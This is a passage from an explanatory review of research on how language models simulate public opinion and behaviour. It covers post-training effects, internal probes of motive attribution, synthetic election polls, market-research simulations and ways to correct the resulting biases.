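Other models have the same problem to different degrees. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked 47 in all 200 tries, but GPT-5.4 picked its most common number, 73, only 11% of the time. Across five models and five sets of odds, single answers missed the target by more than 0.20 in 21 of 25 cases, while lists never missed by more than 0.05.

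### Why raising the temperature doesn't help

An obvious remedy is to make the model's output more random. Before a model picks the next fragment of text, it gives each candidate a score, and a setting called the *temperature*, T, controls how strongly the scores affect the choice:

odds of A over B = exp((score of A − score of B) / T)

A higher temperature brings the odds closer to even, but often not close enough. When Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to choose A 70% of the time and B 30%, A's score was 14.75 higher than B's. That makes the odds about 2.5 million to 1 at a temperature of 1, and about 1,600 to 1 at 2, the highest setting available. Odds of 70 to 30 would require a temperature of about 17, which would also make many unrelated fragments likely, so the reply would probably be nonsense. The temperature needed also depends on the question, and for one set of five options it would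 have been at least 56.

Without instructions about odds, the gap between the scores was 6.5, so telling the model to choose B 30% of the time made it more certain of A, as if the larger percentage marked the correct answer. On 13 of the opinion questions, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 only reduced the distance from Pew's results from 0.479 to 0.463.

### How the error grows during post-training

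Jang and colleagues next compared base models with their post-trained versions on five sets of stated odds. The average distance from the target rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral 7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5 7B. OLMo-2's developers have released a version from each stage of its training, so the team could see where the error grew:

| OLMo-2 version | Distance from the stated odds |
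|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 |
| After training on example answers | 0.321 |
| After training on preferences between answers | 0.411 |
| After rewards for answers that a program can check | 0.442 |

The error rises at every stage, including the one that uses only example answers. Training on rewards sharpens a model's answers, as derived earlier, but it cannot be the whole cause of the increase. Mistral's version had no reward stage, according to its developer's public description.

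The team also tested whether more training of any kind might have the same effect. They used a version of Qwen2.5 whose developer had continued its pre-training on a huge amount of further text, with an emphasis on code. Its distance was 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203.

These comparisons have a weakness. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the team showed them three worked examples first, while the post-trained models got none. A further test removes this difference by keeping the prompt fixed and changing only the model. Post-training changes a model's parameters, and the change is itself a list of numbers that can be scaled up or down:

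parameters = base + α × (post-trained − base)

An α of 0 gives the base model, and an α of 1 gives the post-trained model. Values in between apply part of the change, and 1.25 goes beyond the full change.

| α | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, distance from the odds | 0.236 | 0.234 | 0.254 | 0.274 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
| Qwen2.5, distance from the odds | 0.198 | 0.248 | 0.291 | 0.379 | 0.459 | 0.519 |
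| Qwen2.5, probability of its top answer | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.95 |

The OLMo-2 row covers only the training on example answers. The error grows with the size of the change and keeps growing past the released model, which is strong evidence that the change causes the error. The tested models are small, with about 7 billion parameters, and following stated odds is not the same as representing people. The base models already missed the odds by about 0.2, so post-training made an existing fault worse.

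### Base models at playing people

For opinions, the closest comparison comes from Grief-Albert and colleagues, who gave three pairs of models 59 economic questions from a 2019 Pew survey. To avoid any preference for a particular letter, the models answered in their own words, as in an interview, and another model sorted the replies into Pew's four answer options. The models also estimated the percentages directly. These are the average distances from Pew's results, over the whole public and six groups:

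| | Playing people: base | Playing people: post-trained | Giving percentages: base | Giving percentages: post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

The base models were much better at answering as simulated people, and the two larger post-trained models were better at giving percentages. But the base models barely beat a guess that every answer is equally popular, which gives a distance of 0.271. They did better than that guess in only 11 of 21 comparisons. On a measure that treats near misses on the scale as smaller errors, they beat it in 20 of 21. So a base model places its simulated people near the right end of the scale but doesn't get the share choosing each answer right. When answering as simulated people, the post-trained models did worse than random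 answers would have.

This supports the suspicion that post-trained models scored higher in SimBench partly because Hu and colleagues asked only those models for percentages. The advantage also seems to depend on model size. Hu and colleagues found that OLMo 2's base versions beat the post-trained ones at 7 and 13 billion parameters, and the 7-billion-parameter pair is also the exception in the table above.

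The base models also understated the differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans, to about 70% of their real size, while the post-trained models exaggerated them to about twice their real size. Studies that disagree about whether models exaggerate group differences may therefore have tested different kinds of model as well as used different measures.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison from opinions to behaviour in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They assembled Psych-201, which contains nearly 26 million responses by 208,021 participants in psychology experiments, and measured the probability each model gave to the participants' actual responses. Post-trained models nearly always predicted these responses less well than their base versions did. The average difference was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models tuned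 to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models. But among Qwen models it grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models kept improving.

Post-training must also change which answer a model rates most likely, as well as reducing the variety of its answers. Binz and colleagues found that the most likely answer matched people's choices less often after post-training. If post-training had only raised the probability of that answer, it would have matched as often as before. The drop was largest in experiments on language and on reasoning. In the reasoning experiments, people make mistakes that developers train models to avoid.

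### Which distribution is the model's picture?

These results suggest that many post-trained models represent the public more accurately than their simulated answers show. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, question whether a good description should count in a model's favour. They had three open models answer World Values Survey questions as a typical respondent from each of 66 countries and regions, and compared the enacted distribution (the probabilities of the answer letters) with the described one. The most likely answer differed between the two for 37% of the questions. Some of this disagreement may arise because models tend to prefer particular letters, but it is too common to ignore.

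Liu and colleagues argue that in such cases a good score for the description is weak evidence about the model's behaviour, because the description may favour an answer that the model never gives. The description was also no better than the enacted distribution at identifying the most popular answer, as both scored between 0.75 and 0.81 on a measure that gives partial credit for nearby options. The description was closer to people's answers only in its spread. On a scale from 0 for unanimity to 1 for an even split, people's answers averaged 0.77, the descriptions 0.83 to 0.87 and the enacted distributions 0.17 to 0.51.

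A model that spreads its percentages too evenly across the possible answers can still score well if the population is evenly divided. When the prompt named no country, Mongolia's answers were the second-closest match to the percentages from OLMo 3.1 32B, although the model was trained on almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians are fairly evenly divided on many of the questions, so giving every answer the same percentage scores 0.863 for Mongolia, where 1 is a perfect match. The model scored 0.888. For the United States, equal percentages score 0.800, and the model scored 0.892. The model's scores for the two countries are close, but it improved on equal percentages by 0.025 for Mongolia and 0.092 for the United States.

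The same check applies to the finding that models describe people better than they role-play them, which *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* had reported earlier. In Grief-Albert and colleagues' test, a guess that gave every answer the same percentage was 0.271 from Pew's results, the post-trained Qwen3 was 0.213 away and Claude Opus 4.6 was 0.142 away. Much of Qwen3's result could come from spreading its percentages evenly across the answers, but Claude's error was about half that of the equal guess, so its percentages must contain information about the public.

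For users, the distribution that matters is the one they get. Someone who asks a chatbot what Egyptians think about divorce gets the model's description. A researcher who fills a simulated town with personas gets the enacted distribution, and its errors matter even if the model could have described the town correctly. The description is more useful for finding the cause of an error, as long as it is clearly more accurate than assigning every answer equal probability.

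### Reading opinions from a model's internal state

Researchers can also skip the answer and examine the computation that leads to it. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called *activations*, often thousands of them. A *linear probe* is a simple formula that tries to read one property from this list. It multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

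score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

The researcher chooses the weights using examples where the property is known, such as texts by supporters of different parties. If the scores are right for new examples, the activations contain the information, though the model may not use it.

In *Reading Between the Tokens*, Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) used probes to find parts of seven models that promote the names of particular political parties. They gave the models descriptions of voters in six national elections, measured how strongly each description activated these parts, and added up the results. The totals were often closer to election surveys than the models' output probabilities were. The improvement varied between countries, parties and models, so the internal measurements aren't a dependable replacement for the output probabilities.

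*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) tested whether the distances between groups inside a model match real differences of opinion. It covered 169 groups defined by two traits, such as Democrats aged 18 to 29, and compared how far apart each pair was in Pew surveys and in the activations of Mistral 7B. At the best locations in the model, the two sets of distances had a correlation of up to 0.63, after correction for searching more than a thousand locations. For groups defined by race and religion, the correlation was only 0.21 to 0.32.

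The model hardly used this information. When Robbani replaced the whole identity in the prompt with a different one, the predicted opinions moved by less than 2% of their error, and not towards the new group's real answers. A probe on one small component gave estimates 21–31% closer to the surveys than the model's own answers, but this comparison favours the probe because Robbani fitted it to other groups' survey answers. The probe also couldn't predict which group would agree more with any particular question, so the internal map was right about groups in general but too coarse to replace a survey.

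### Why models attribute so little malice

The earlier study of a whistleblower's motives couldn't show whether models fail to represent malice as a possible motive or represent it but leave it out of their replies. A model might well leave it out, since raters may dislike a reply that accuses someone who reports fraud. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) looked inside a model to find out which was happening.

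The experiment used the same story about Dr Bauer and a colleague's false billing, and the same four motives: duty, concern for others, self-interest and intent to harm. The model was the post-trained version of Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google. In each version of the story, it played 200 respondents and rated 12 statements about Dr Bauer's motives from 1 to 6.

To train the probes, Wu and Shi wrote short texts about 70 everyday events, such as telling a landlord or a coach about something. Each event had four versions that differed only in the sentence explaining why the person acted, so a probe could not succeed by recognising the act. Three volunteers who read the texts agreed with the intended motive 98% of the time.

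Wu and Shi took two readings at the point where the model was about to give its rating. The *internal* reading is the probe's score, and the *expressed* reading is the average rating implied by the model's probabilities for the digits 1 to 6. They put both on one scale:

reading = (value − average for texts stating the opposite) / (average for texts stating the motive − average for texts stating the opposite)

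A reading of 1 means the motive is as strong as in a text that states it outright, and 0 means it is as weak as in a text that states the opposite. Duty was paired with intent to harm, and concern for others with self-interest. If the model registered signs of intent to harm without expressing them, the expressed reading for harm would be well below the internal one.

| Motive | Tells compliance office: internal | Expressed | Tells authorities: internal | Expressed |
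|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 | 0.66 | 1.26 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Intent to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

The internal readings for self-interest and harm were low, and the model's ratings were not significantly lower than those readings. This suggests that the model had formed hardly any suspicion, rather than hiding one. For harm, the ratings were slightly lower than the readings, and the test wasn't precise enough to rule out a small amount of withholding.

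For virtue, by contrast, the model's ratings of duty and concern for others were far above its internal readings. It rated Dr Bauer as more dutiful than the people in texts that state duty as the motive. Its internal readings of concern for others and of self-interest, the opposite motive, were both close to zero. The model therefore seems to have had little internal sign of either motive, but it still reported a good deal of concern for others.

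Two results suggest that the probe for malice can detect it, which makes a low reading meaningful. When the story said outright that Dr Bauer wanted to harm the colleague, the internal reading rose to between 0.90 and 1.01. A sentence that gave Dr Bauer a grudge raised the internal reading by 0.24 and the expressed one by 0.20. For self-interest, a sentence about a rivalry for a job raised the expressed reading by 0.50 but the internal one by only 0.03, so the model must have used information that the self-interest probe missed. The finding about harm is therefore more secure than the one about self-interest.

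### What the model writes in its own words

Rating scales introduce the idea of malice to the respondent, so Wu and Shi also compared open answers. In an earlier study, 201 people read about Stephan, an insurance employee who learns that colleagues have misled customers, and wrote why they thought he acted as he did. Depending on what Stephan did, 8.5–16.3% of them mentioned wanting to harm, embarrass or get back at the colleagues. Gemma gave such a motive in 0–1% of its completions of the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to".

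Adding a sentence that gave Stephan a grudge raised the model's rate of attributing malice to 55–93%, while a sentence of similar length about moving an armchair left it at 0–7%. So the model can attribute malice, but unlike some people, it almost never does so without a stated reason. The comparison with people isn't exact, because they wrote in German and the model in English, and a Claude model sorted all the answers into categories. It agreed closely with the original researchers on the human answers (a correlation of 0.91), so sorting errors are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

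### Changing the internal state

Probes show what a model's activations contain, and changing the activations can show what affects its answers. For each motive, Wu and Shi took the average activations for texts stating it and subtracted the average for texts stating the opposite. They then added a multiple of this difference to the model's activations just before it answered. They pushed the model towards self-interest or harm, and away from duty or concern for others, until its average rating matched people's.

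| Motive | Model's rating minus people's, before | Multiple needed to match people |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | +0.37 | 0.90 |
| Concern for others | +0.53 | 0.27 |
| Self-interest | −0.89 | 0.92 |
| Intent to harm | −0.70 | 0.88 |

Pushing the model towards harm corrected its ratings for harm and almost corrected those for self-interest, shrinking the gap to −0.06. This fits the finding that malice was missing inside the model, because adding it changed the ratings smoothly. The ratings for duty hardly changed until the multiple reached 0.8, then fell steeply. By the time they matched people's ratings, those for concern for others were 0.81 points too low.

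No single change made the model's ratings resemble people's on all four motives. Pushing towards harm even increased the excess in concern for others, from 0.53 to 0.78. The changes seem to have affected something broader than a single motive, perhaps how favourably the model represents a person overall. They also don't confirm that the model uses the information the probes detect. When Wu and Shi moved the activations along the harm probe's own weights, the ratings barely changed until the push was so large that the model stopped answering with a number.

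### How far the findings about motives reach

The ratings themselves are not peculiar to Gemma. In October 2026, Wu and Shi gave the same statements to four recent Claude models: Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. When Dr Bauer reported the fraud, all four differed from people in the same direction:

| Motive | Claude models' ratings minus people's |
|---|---|
| Concern for others | +0.59 to +1.59 |
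| Self-interest | −0.10 to −1.46 |
| Intent to harm | −0.08 to −1.71 |
| Duty, after telling a newspaper | +0.47 to +1.21 |

The Claude models' ratings for duty were within 0.4 points of people's when Dr Bauer told the compliance office or the authorities. The idealised picture of whistleblowers therefore persists in much stronger models than those in the earlier study. It doesn't extend to everyone in the story, since Gemma rated a Dr Bauer who kept quiet lower than people did on duty and concern for others as well as on the selfish motives.

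There is much less evidence for the explanation than for the ratings. Wu and Shi took internal readings from one fairly small model on one scenario. They had no access to the Claude models' activations, so the same ratings could have a different cause in those models. A linear probe detects only information that a weighted sum of activations can pick out, so a low reading doesn't rule out malice represented in some other form. The readings also depend on which texts define zero, although the surplus of virtue appeared under all three definitions they tried.

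It is also unclear whether post-training removed a tendency to infer malice. Wu and Shi tested the base version of Gemma 4 12B too, but its ratings barely distinguished texts that stated a motive from texts that stated the opposite, so they could not usefully be compared with the post-trained model's. The base model's internal readings for harm were no higher than the post-trained model's, so they give no evidence that it was more inclined to infer malice.

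All of these tests have the model answer as a respondent. A model that never suspects Dr Bauer of revenge when it answers as a member of the public might still, if asked, correctly estimate what share of the public would suspect revenge.

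## Use in polling, research and everyday advice

Pollsters, campaigns and companies already use language models to simulate people, and ordinary users ask chatbots what others will think of them. Elections are a good test of the simulations, because the result can't be in the training data of a model that is queried before election day.

### The 2026 midterms

Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* describes a test on 14 competitive races. For each state, the team drew 1,000 personas from a breakdown of the population that matched the 2024 election result and Pew's 2026 figures for party identification. GPT-6-sol, a leading OpenAI model, then gave the probability that each persona would vote for each candidate. The team fixed these forecasts five weeks before the election and later compared them with polling averages from the same day:

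| | Synthetic samples | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the margin, root mean square | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The root mean square is the square root of the average squared error, so it gives large misses extra weight. It combines a lean shared by all the races with errors that differ from race to race:

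(root mean square)² = (average lean)² + (spread around the lean)²

With the lean removed, the spread is about 6.0 points for the synthetic samples and 5.1 for the polls. The synthetic samples were therefore slightly worse on both lean and spread, but 14 races are too few to measure the difference precisely.

Verasight, which sells surveys of real people, built the synthetic surveys itself. But the polls set a low standard. Morris (2026), who also co-wrote the Verasight report, writes in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* that Democrats beat their final polling averages by 3.5 points across the year's races, the fourth-largest polling miss since 1998.

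Most demographic divides among the simulated voters ran in the right direction but were too small, whereas Smith found exaggerated divides in Pew's synthetic surveys. The difference may arise because Verasight recorded a probability for each persona, so a persona with a 60% chance of voting Democratic counted as 0.6 of a vote rather than a whole one. The errors were largest for young people, independents and people who hadn't voted in 2024. The 2024 nonvoters mattered a great deal this time because those who turned out voted about 71% to 25% for Democrats.

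An academic test of the same midterms went wrong in the other direction. Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026), in *Polling Without People*, simulated the national vote for the House of Representatives. They gave their personas life stories, memories of major events and, in some cases, news to read, then took them through the steps by which a person might answer a pollster. Montanaro and Conley (2026), in *The midterms were the largest win for either party in 50 years*, put the actual vote at 56% to 42%:

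| | Democratic margin | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic personas | 18.7 points | 4.7 too Democratic |
| Polling average | 8.7 points | 5.3 too Republican |
| Result | about 14 points | – |

Jonaitis and colleagues could compare their method only with polls, and concluded that it leaned left. It did, but by about half as much as the polls suggested. Still, being as accurate as the polls on a single number is weak evidence for the method. The added life stories and news moved the personas towards the Democrats, which happened to help in a year when the polls had underestimated the Democrats. If the polls had been right, the personas would have missed by ten points.

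Together, the two tests give no reason to expect synthetic voters to lean consistently towards either party, so a campaign couldn't correct the results by subtracting a known bias.

Real polls also provide data that can help explain why they failed. Morris blames the pollsters' turnout models. In his own polls from September and October, people who said they would definitely vote favoured Democrats by 15.2 points, close to the final result. It is easy to find a subgroup that fits once the votes are in, but this one also matched the real electorate in how it had voted in 2024. A synthetic sample contains no new information about what voters were thinking in October.

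The University of Salford's *Most AI models predicted a Reform win in Makerfield* describes a similar test that British researchers ran on a by-election in June 2026. Labour won by a landslide, but most of the models picked Reform. GPT-5.4-mini came close to the real result, though the researchers point out that nobody could have known beforehand which model to believe. They think voters simulated from demographics alone vote according to stereotype.

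Models also have an advantage on elections because the subject is heavily polled. In June 2026, Verasight compared another synthetic poll with its own surveys. The error was 1.8 points on voting intentions for Congress and 2.1 on approval of President Trump, but 11.0 on a question about the federal budget and 12.8 on whether people had heard about recent events in Venezuela. Raising the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 cut the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. With real people chosen at random, ten times as many respondents would cut the sampling error to about a third. A margin of error calculated from the number of simulated respondents therefore does not measure how accurate a synthetic poll is.

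### Focus groups without people

Campaigns also use focus groups to learn why voters think as they do. A moderator brings together perhaps six to ten people for up to two hours and watches how they argue. These groups are slow to organise, and one loud participant can dominate the discussion. Companies now offer to replace these groups with language models that play the participants.

*Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for when a political party should accept a simulated group of voters in place of a real one. If the party wants to see how people form and defend their views in conversation, the paper rules out simulation entirely, because simulated participants tend to agree too readily and drift out of character, and minority views disappear. If the party only wants to compare messages, the answer depends on how much harm a wrong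 result could do and how well the simulation is grounded in data about real voters. Generic personas may be good enough for an internal brainstorm. For the most consequential decisions, a simulation can suggest what to test, but the party has to involve real voters before it acts.

Novelli and colleagues based the rules on other people's findings and did not test them on a campaign. The part about messages fits the experiments on predicting treatment effects, in which simulations were better at ranking effects than at predicting their size.

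The ban on simulating conversation is harder to assess without a direct comparison between real and simulated groups. The main reason for the ban is plausible. Novelli told Laura Karpas in the podcast episode *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (2026) that language models imitate average behaviour well and outliers badly, and that in politics outliers can change other people's minds. A simulated group without its one stubborn participant loses that person's answers and whatever the others would have said in response.

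The low cost of simulations creates another risk, which Novelli and colleagues call "results shopping". A faction that dislikes the outcome of one simulation can run another. If each simulation has a one-in-five chance of favouring a weak slogan, the chance that at least one of ten independent runs favours it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Factions can misuse real focus groups too, but recruiting ten takes weeks and others in the party would notice.

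### The Colgate study and its 90%

Market researchers often cite *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025), a study by staff at the consumer-goods company Colgate-Palmolive and the firm PyMC Labs. The study used 57 surveys in which a total of 9,300 Americans each rated how likely they were to buy one proposed personal care product, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash then played consumers with the same demographic traits.

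When the models had to reply with a number, they nearly always chose 3, while most people chose 4 or 5. The team therefore let each simulated consumer answer in words. A second program turned the reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar this was to five reference statements, one for each rating. The similarities became probabilities:

probability of a rating ∝ its similarity − the lowest of the five similarities

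For instance, if "I'd probably buy it" had similarities of 0.50, 0.52, 0.56, 0.62 and 0.60 to the statements for 1 to 5, the reply would count as 0% of a 1, 7% of a 2, 20% of a 3, 40% of a 4 and 33% of a 5.

This brought the spread of ratings much closer to people's. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, GPT-4o's score rose from 0.26 to 0.88. However, the conversion creates some of that spread, because it divides even a single reply among several ratings. A realistic spread therefore doesn't show that the simulated consumers disagreed with one another as real ones do.

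The study's best-known result is that the method achieved 90% of human test–retest reliability. The 90% is a ratio of two correlations. The team split each survey's participants into two random halves and calculated

(correlation between simulated and human averages) / (correlation between the two human halves)

Both correlations are across the 57 products, so they measure whether products that score high with one group also score high with the other. *Can AI predict what customers will buy?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the first correlation as 0.72, which implies that the second was about 0.80. The simulated averages therefore accounted for roughly half of the variation between products (0.72 squared is about 0.52). The 90% figure doesn't mean that the models predicted 90% of people's answers. Unlike Park and colleagues' participants, no one in this study took a survey twice.

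A digital twin can exceed people's own consistency, and a simulation can likewise exceed the correlation between the human halves, which Maier and colleagues treat as the maximum. Each half contains some random error, and both errors lower the correlation between the halves. A program that knew every product's true average would have no error of its own, so its correlation with either half would be about √0.80, or 0.89, which is 112% on the study's scale.

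The products were only concepts, so the surveys recorded what people said they would buy rather than actual purchases. People overstate how often they go to church, and they may overstate what they will buy too. The ranking would still be useful if they did so equally for every product, but they might exaggerate more for products that make them look responsible, such as refillable bottles. In that case, even a simulation that matched the survey perfectly could rank the wrong product first.

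In one of the study's experiments, the team removed the demographic traits from Gemini's instructions. The spread of ratings then matched people's even better, at 0.91, and the average rating was exactly right, but the reliability score fell from 92% to 50%. The simulated consumers had become generally enthusiastic and much worse at telling popular products from unpopular ones, so a company that checked only the distribution of ratings would have chosen the worse version.

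The language models' result is still an achievement, because they had seen no survey answers. A conventional machine-learning program trained on half of the surveys scored only 65% on the others. But the team wrote and adjusted the reference statements by hand for these same 57 surveys, so the score on new surveys could be lower. Maier and colleagues expect the method to work less well for products that people seldom discuss online.

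According to Popular AI, a 2026 study by the Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions found that simulated consumers agreed with real ones on about 79% of brand choices but were too positive about brands. Colgate's simulated consumers erred in the other direction, rating the less attractive products lower than people did. As with the midterm forecasts, correcting for the error found in one study would have made the other's results worse.

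### When users ask what other people think

A person who asks a chatbot whether her colleagues would resent her for reporting a mistake is using it as an opinion poll of a small group. Nobody has polled her colleagues, so the model has no published answer to draw on. She is also unlikely to check the reply against a survey.

Such replies could change what users believe about other people without changing the users' own opinions. Persuasion experiments would miss this effect because they measure only the user's own opinion before and after a conversation. For example, a user might still think that reporting the mistake is right but change their estimate of how many colleagues agree, and act differently as a result.

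The necessary experiment is simple. Participants guess what share of some group would do or approve of something, read a chatbot's answer and guess again, while a control group reads something unrelated. The weight that participants give to the chatbot is

(second guess − first guess) / (chatbot's figure − first guess)

Suppose that 40% of a company's staff would approve of a colleague who reports a mistake. An employee guesses 50%, and a chatbot estimates 80%. If she then revises her guess to 65%, she has moved halfway toward the chatbot's estimate, a weight of 0.5, and her error has grown from 10 points to 25. Had she first guessed 90% and used a more accurate chatbot, the same weight would have reduced her error. The experimenter therefore needs the true figure, as well as her two guesses, to tell whether the chatbot helped.

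Nobody seems to have published an experiment on whether chatbots' claims about what people think or do change how people see each other. In the nearest work with human participants, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) had 3,552 people play two-player economic games. Players became less fair, trusting, trustworthy and cooperative when ChatGPT made their partner's decisions. The study did not test the effect of chatbots' claims about people.

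### Models as judges of cooperation

People also ask chatbots to judge particular acts, such as a neighbour's refusal to lend money to someone who never repays it. Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) studied the effects such judgements could have in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*. Neither of the study's two parts had human participants.

In the first part of their study, Pires and colleagues gave 21 models 43,200 short descriptions in which one person helps or refuses to help someone with a good or bad reputation. The models had to label the first person good or bad. Nearly all of them labelled people good for helping someone with a good reputation and bad for refusing. Most also labelled people good for helping someone with a bad reputation, but they differed on whether refusing was acceptable. Newer and larger models were usually more likely to accept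 a refusal. Many models' labels also changed with the gender and cultural background that the people's names suggested.

The second part is a mathematical model of a population of 100. Its members repeatedly decide whether to pay a cost to give someone else a benefit five times as large. Some always help, some never do, and others help only people with a good reputation. Members tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. Everyone judges everyone else by the same rule, and the rule determines how much cooperation survives:

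| Rule | Helping a bad person is | Refusing a bad person is | Share of encounters with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Bad | Good | 96% |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | 75% |
| Image score | Good | Bad | 51% |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 24% |

Shunning does badly because anyone who meets a person with a bad reputation also gets a bad reputation, whatever they do. Most of the language models fell between the image score and simple standing norms, a range that gives a cooperation rate of 50–75%. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging.

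The order changes if people form their own opinions of each other instead of sharing one public record. Under stern judging, if Ana thinks Carl is bad and Ben thinks he is good, Ana's refusal to help Carl makes her look bad to Ben, so one disagreement leads to another. Cooperation under Llama's rule then falls almost to zero. Image score holds up better because it ignores the recipient's reputation.

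The percentages in the table are calculated from assumptions, not observed in people. The largest assumption is that everybody consults the same language model and fully adopts its verdict. Pires and colleagues cite evidence that models can influence people's judgements, but say that researchers have hardly explored whether this includes judgements about cooperation. They also didn't compare the models' verdicts with people's, so we can't tell from the study whether the models misrepresent how people judge a refusal. The study does show that two popular assistants could give opposite answers about the neighbour, and that the difference could matter if enough people followed them.

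### Feedback into surveys and training data

A model's errors could also pass to later models. If published polls include its simulated answers and developers train the next model on those polls, that model could learn the guesses as if they were facts about the public.

How far the errors grow depends on how many real people remain in the surveys. Suppose that 60% of the public hold a view, and that each new model learns the latest survey's figures but exaggerates the majority by squaring the odds, about as strongly as typicality bias did in the earlier example. Odds of 1.5 to 1 become 2.25 to 1, so the first model says 69%. The next survey then includes the model's answers, and the cycle repeats:

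| Survey | A quarter of the answers come from the model | All of them do |
|---|---|---|
| First | 62.3% | 69.2% |
| Second | 63.3% | 83.5% |
| Third | 63.7% | 96.2% |
| Fourth | 63.9% | 99.8% |

These invented numbers show why fresh human answers matter. In the middle column, real respondents keep the error to about four points however long the cycle continues, while in the last column the minority disappears.

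*AI polls are fake polls*, an article on Nate Silver's website, describes a pollster that has already added 114 AI agents to 373 real respondents, so that 23% of the sample was simulated. If the agents were ten points off on a question, they would move the published figure by 2.3 points, and few readers would notice. Counting them as people would also shrink the apparent margin of error from about 5.1 points to 4.4. In another case, the news site Axios reported the answers of simulated respondents, sold by the company Aaru, as the views of "people".

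Pollsters are likely to use more synthetic respondents. FiftyPlusOne's *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026) notes that the survey company Qualtrics now lets clients combine human and synthetic panels on one platform. Some model answers may also enter surveys without the pollster's knowledge, since participants paid per questionnaire can have a chatbot fill it in. An article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which Verasight discusses in a client newsletter, warns that AI threatens online surveys, but that warning is not an estimate of how many answers are already fake.

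Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies campaigns at Syracuse University, told Karpas she worries that political leaders will learn what the public thinks from AI and then repeat it to the public. This could happen without any survey, though nobody seems to have measured whether it does.

The evidence for the step from polls to training data is only indirect. Models are most accurate on the questions that pollsters ask most often, which suggests that they learn from published results. They would presumably also learn from published synthetic results, but no study seems to have traced an error from a simulated poll into a later model. FiftyPlusOne, which averages polls, now excludes synthetic ones. This protects its averages, but the excluded polls and the news stories about them stay online, where developers collect training text.

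## Tests of ways to correct the picture

The easiest way to correct a model's picture of people is to change the prompt. Earlier tests showed that asking for percentages and averaging over several wordings both help, but neither targets the model's tendency to make people look good. Other corrections change the personas or the model itself, or combine the model's predictions with results from a small survey.

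### Asking what "this respondent" would think

People answer sensitive questions more frankly when the question is about someone else. In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) tested this kind of rewording on three models. They drew 5,441 profiles from the 2020 American National Election Studies and had each model answer ten of the survey's questions for every profile. The original wording describes a person and then asks, for example, whether "you" favour more government spending on health insurance. The new wording asks how "this respondent" would assess it. They also edited four of the questions in other ways, such as removing loaded words like "good" and "bad".

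Nine of the questions have one answer that is more socially desirable than the others, and on average all three models leaned towards it more than people did. The table gives the average size of the gap between models and people, regardless of direction. On a question with unordered answers, a gap of 0.20 means the share choosing the desirable answer differs by 20 percentage points between the model and people.

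| Model | Gap, original wording | Change, full rewording | Change, third person only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.31 | −0.07 | −0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.18 | +0.04 | +0.03 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.20 | −0.05 | −0.04 |

The best result for GPT-4.1-mini reduced its gap by about a quarter. With only nine questions, chance could explain three of the six changes: both for Llama 70B, and the one from the full rewording for GPT-4.1-mini. Adding a preamble with a request for sincerity and a promise not to judge, another technique from human surveys, increased GPT-4.1-mini's gap by 0.07.

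The improvement carried over to some new data. Eight of the questions appeared again in the 2024 survey, and rewording helped GPT-4.1-mini on the same four in both years: climate change, racial diversity, drug addiction and gay marriage. Of ten World Values Survey questions, only two improved on both of the study's measures in all three countries tested (the Netherlands, Germany and Britain). The desirable answer was always the more left-leaning one, so a smaller gap might partly reflect a weaker political lean. Since the same rewording seemed to help one Llama model and harm another, a researcher would need human answers to know whether to use it.

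### Personas that depart from their party's line

Simulated people's opinions are too strongly correlated with one another, and rewording the question doesn't fix this. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* measured the correlations in three model families and three American surveys. Opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as in real people, and political party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in answers.

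Raising the temperature, instructing the model to be diverse or giving each persona a life story can lower these correlations, but mostly by making the persona's answers more random. When real people answered the same questions twice, ten days apart, 8.1% of their answers crossed the scale's midpoint. With these remedies, 15–18% of answers did so for personas played by the open model Qwen3.8-27B.

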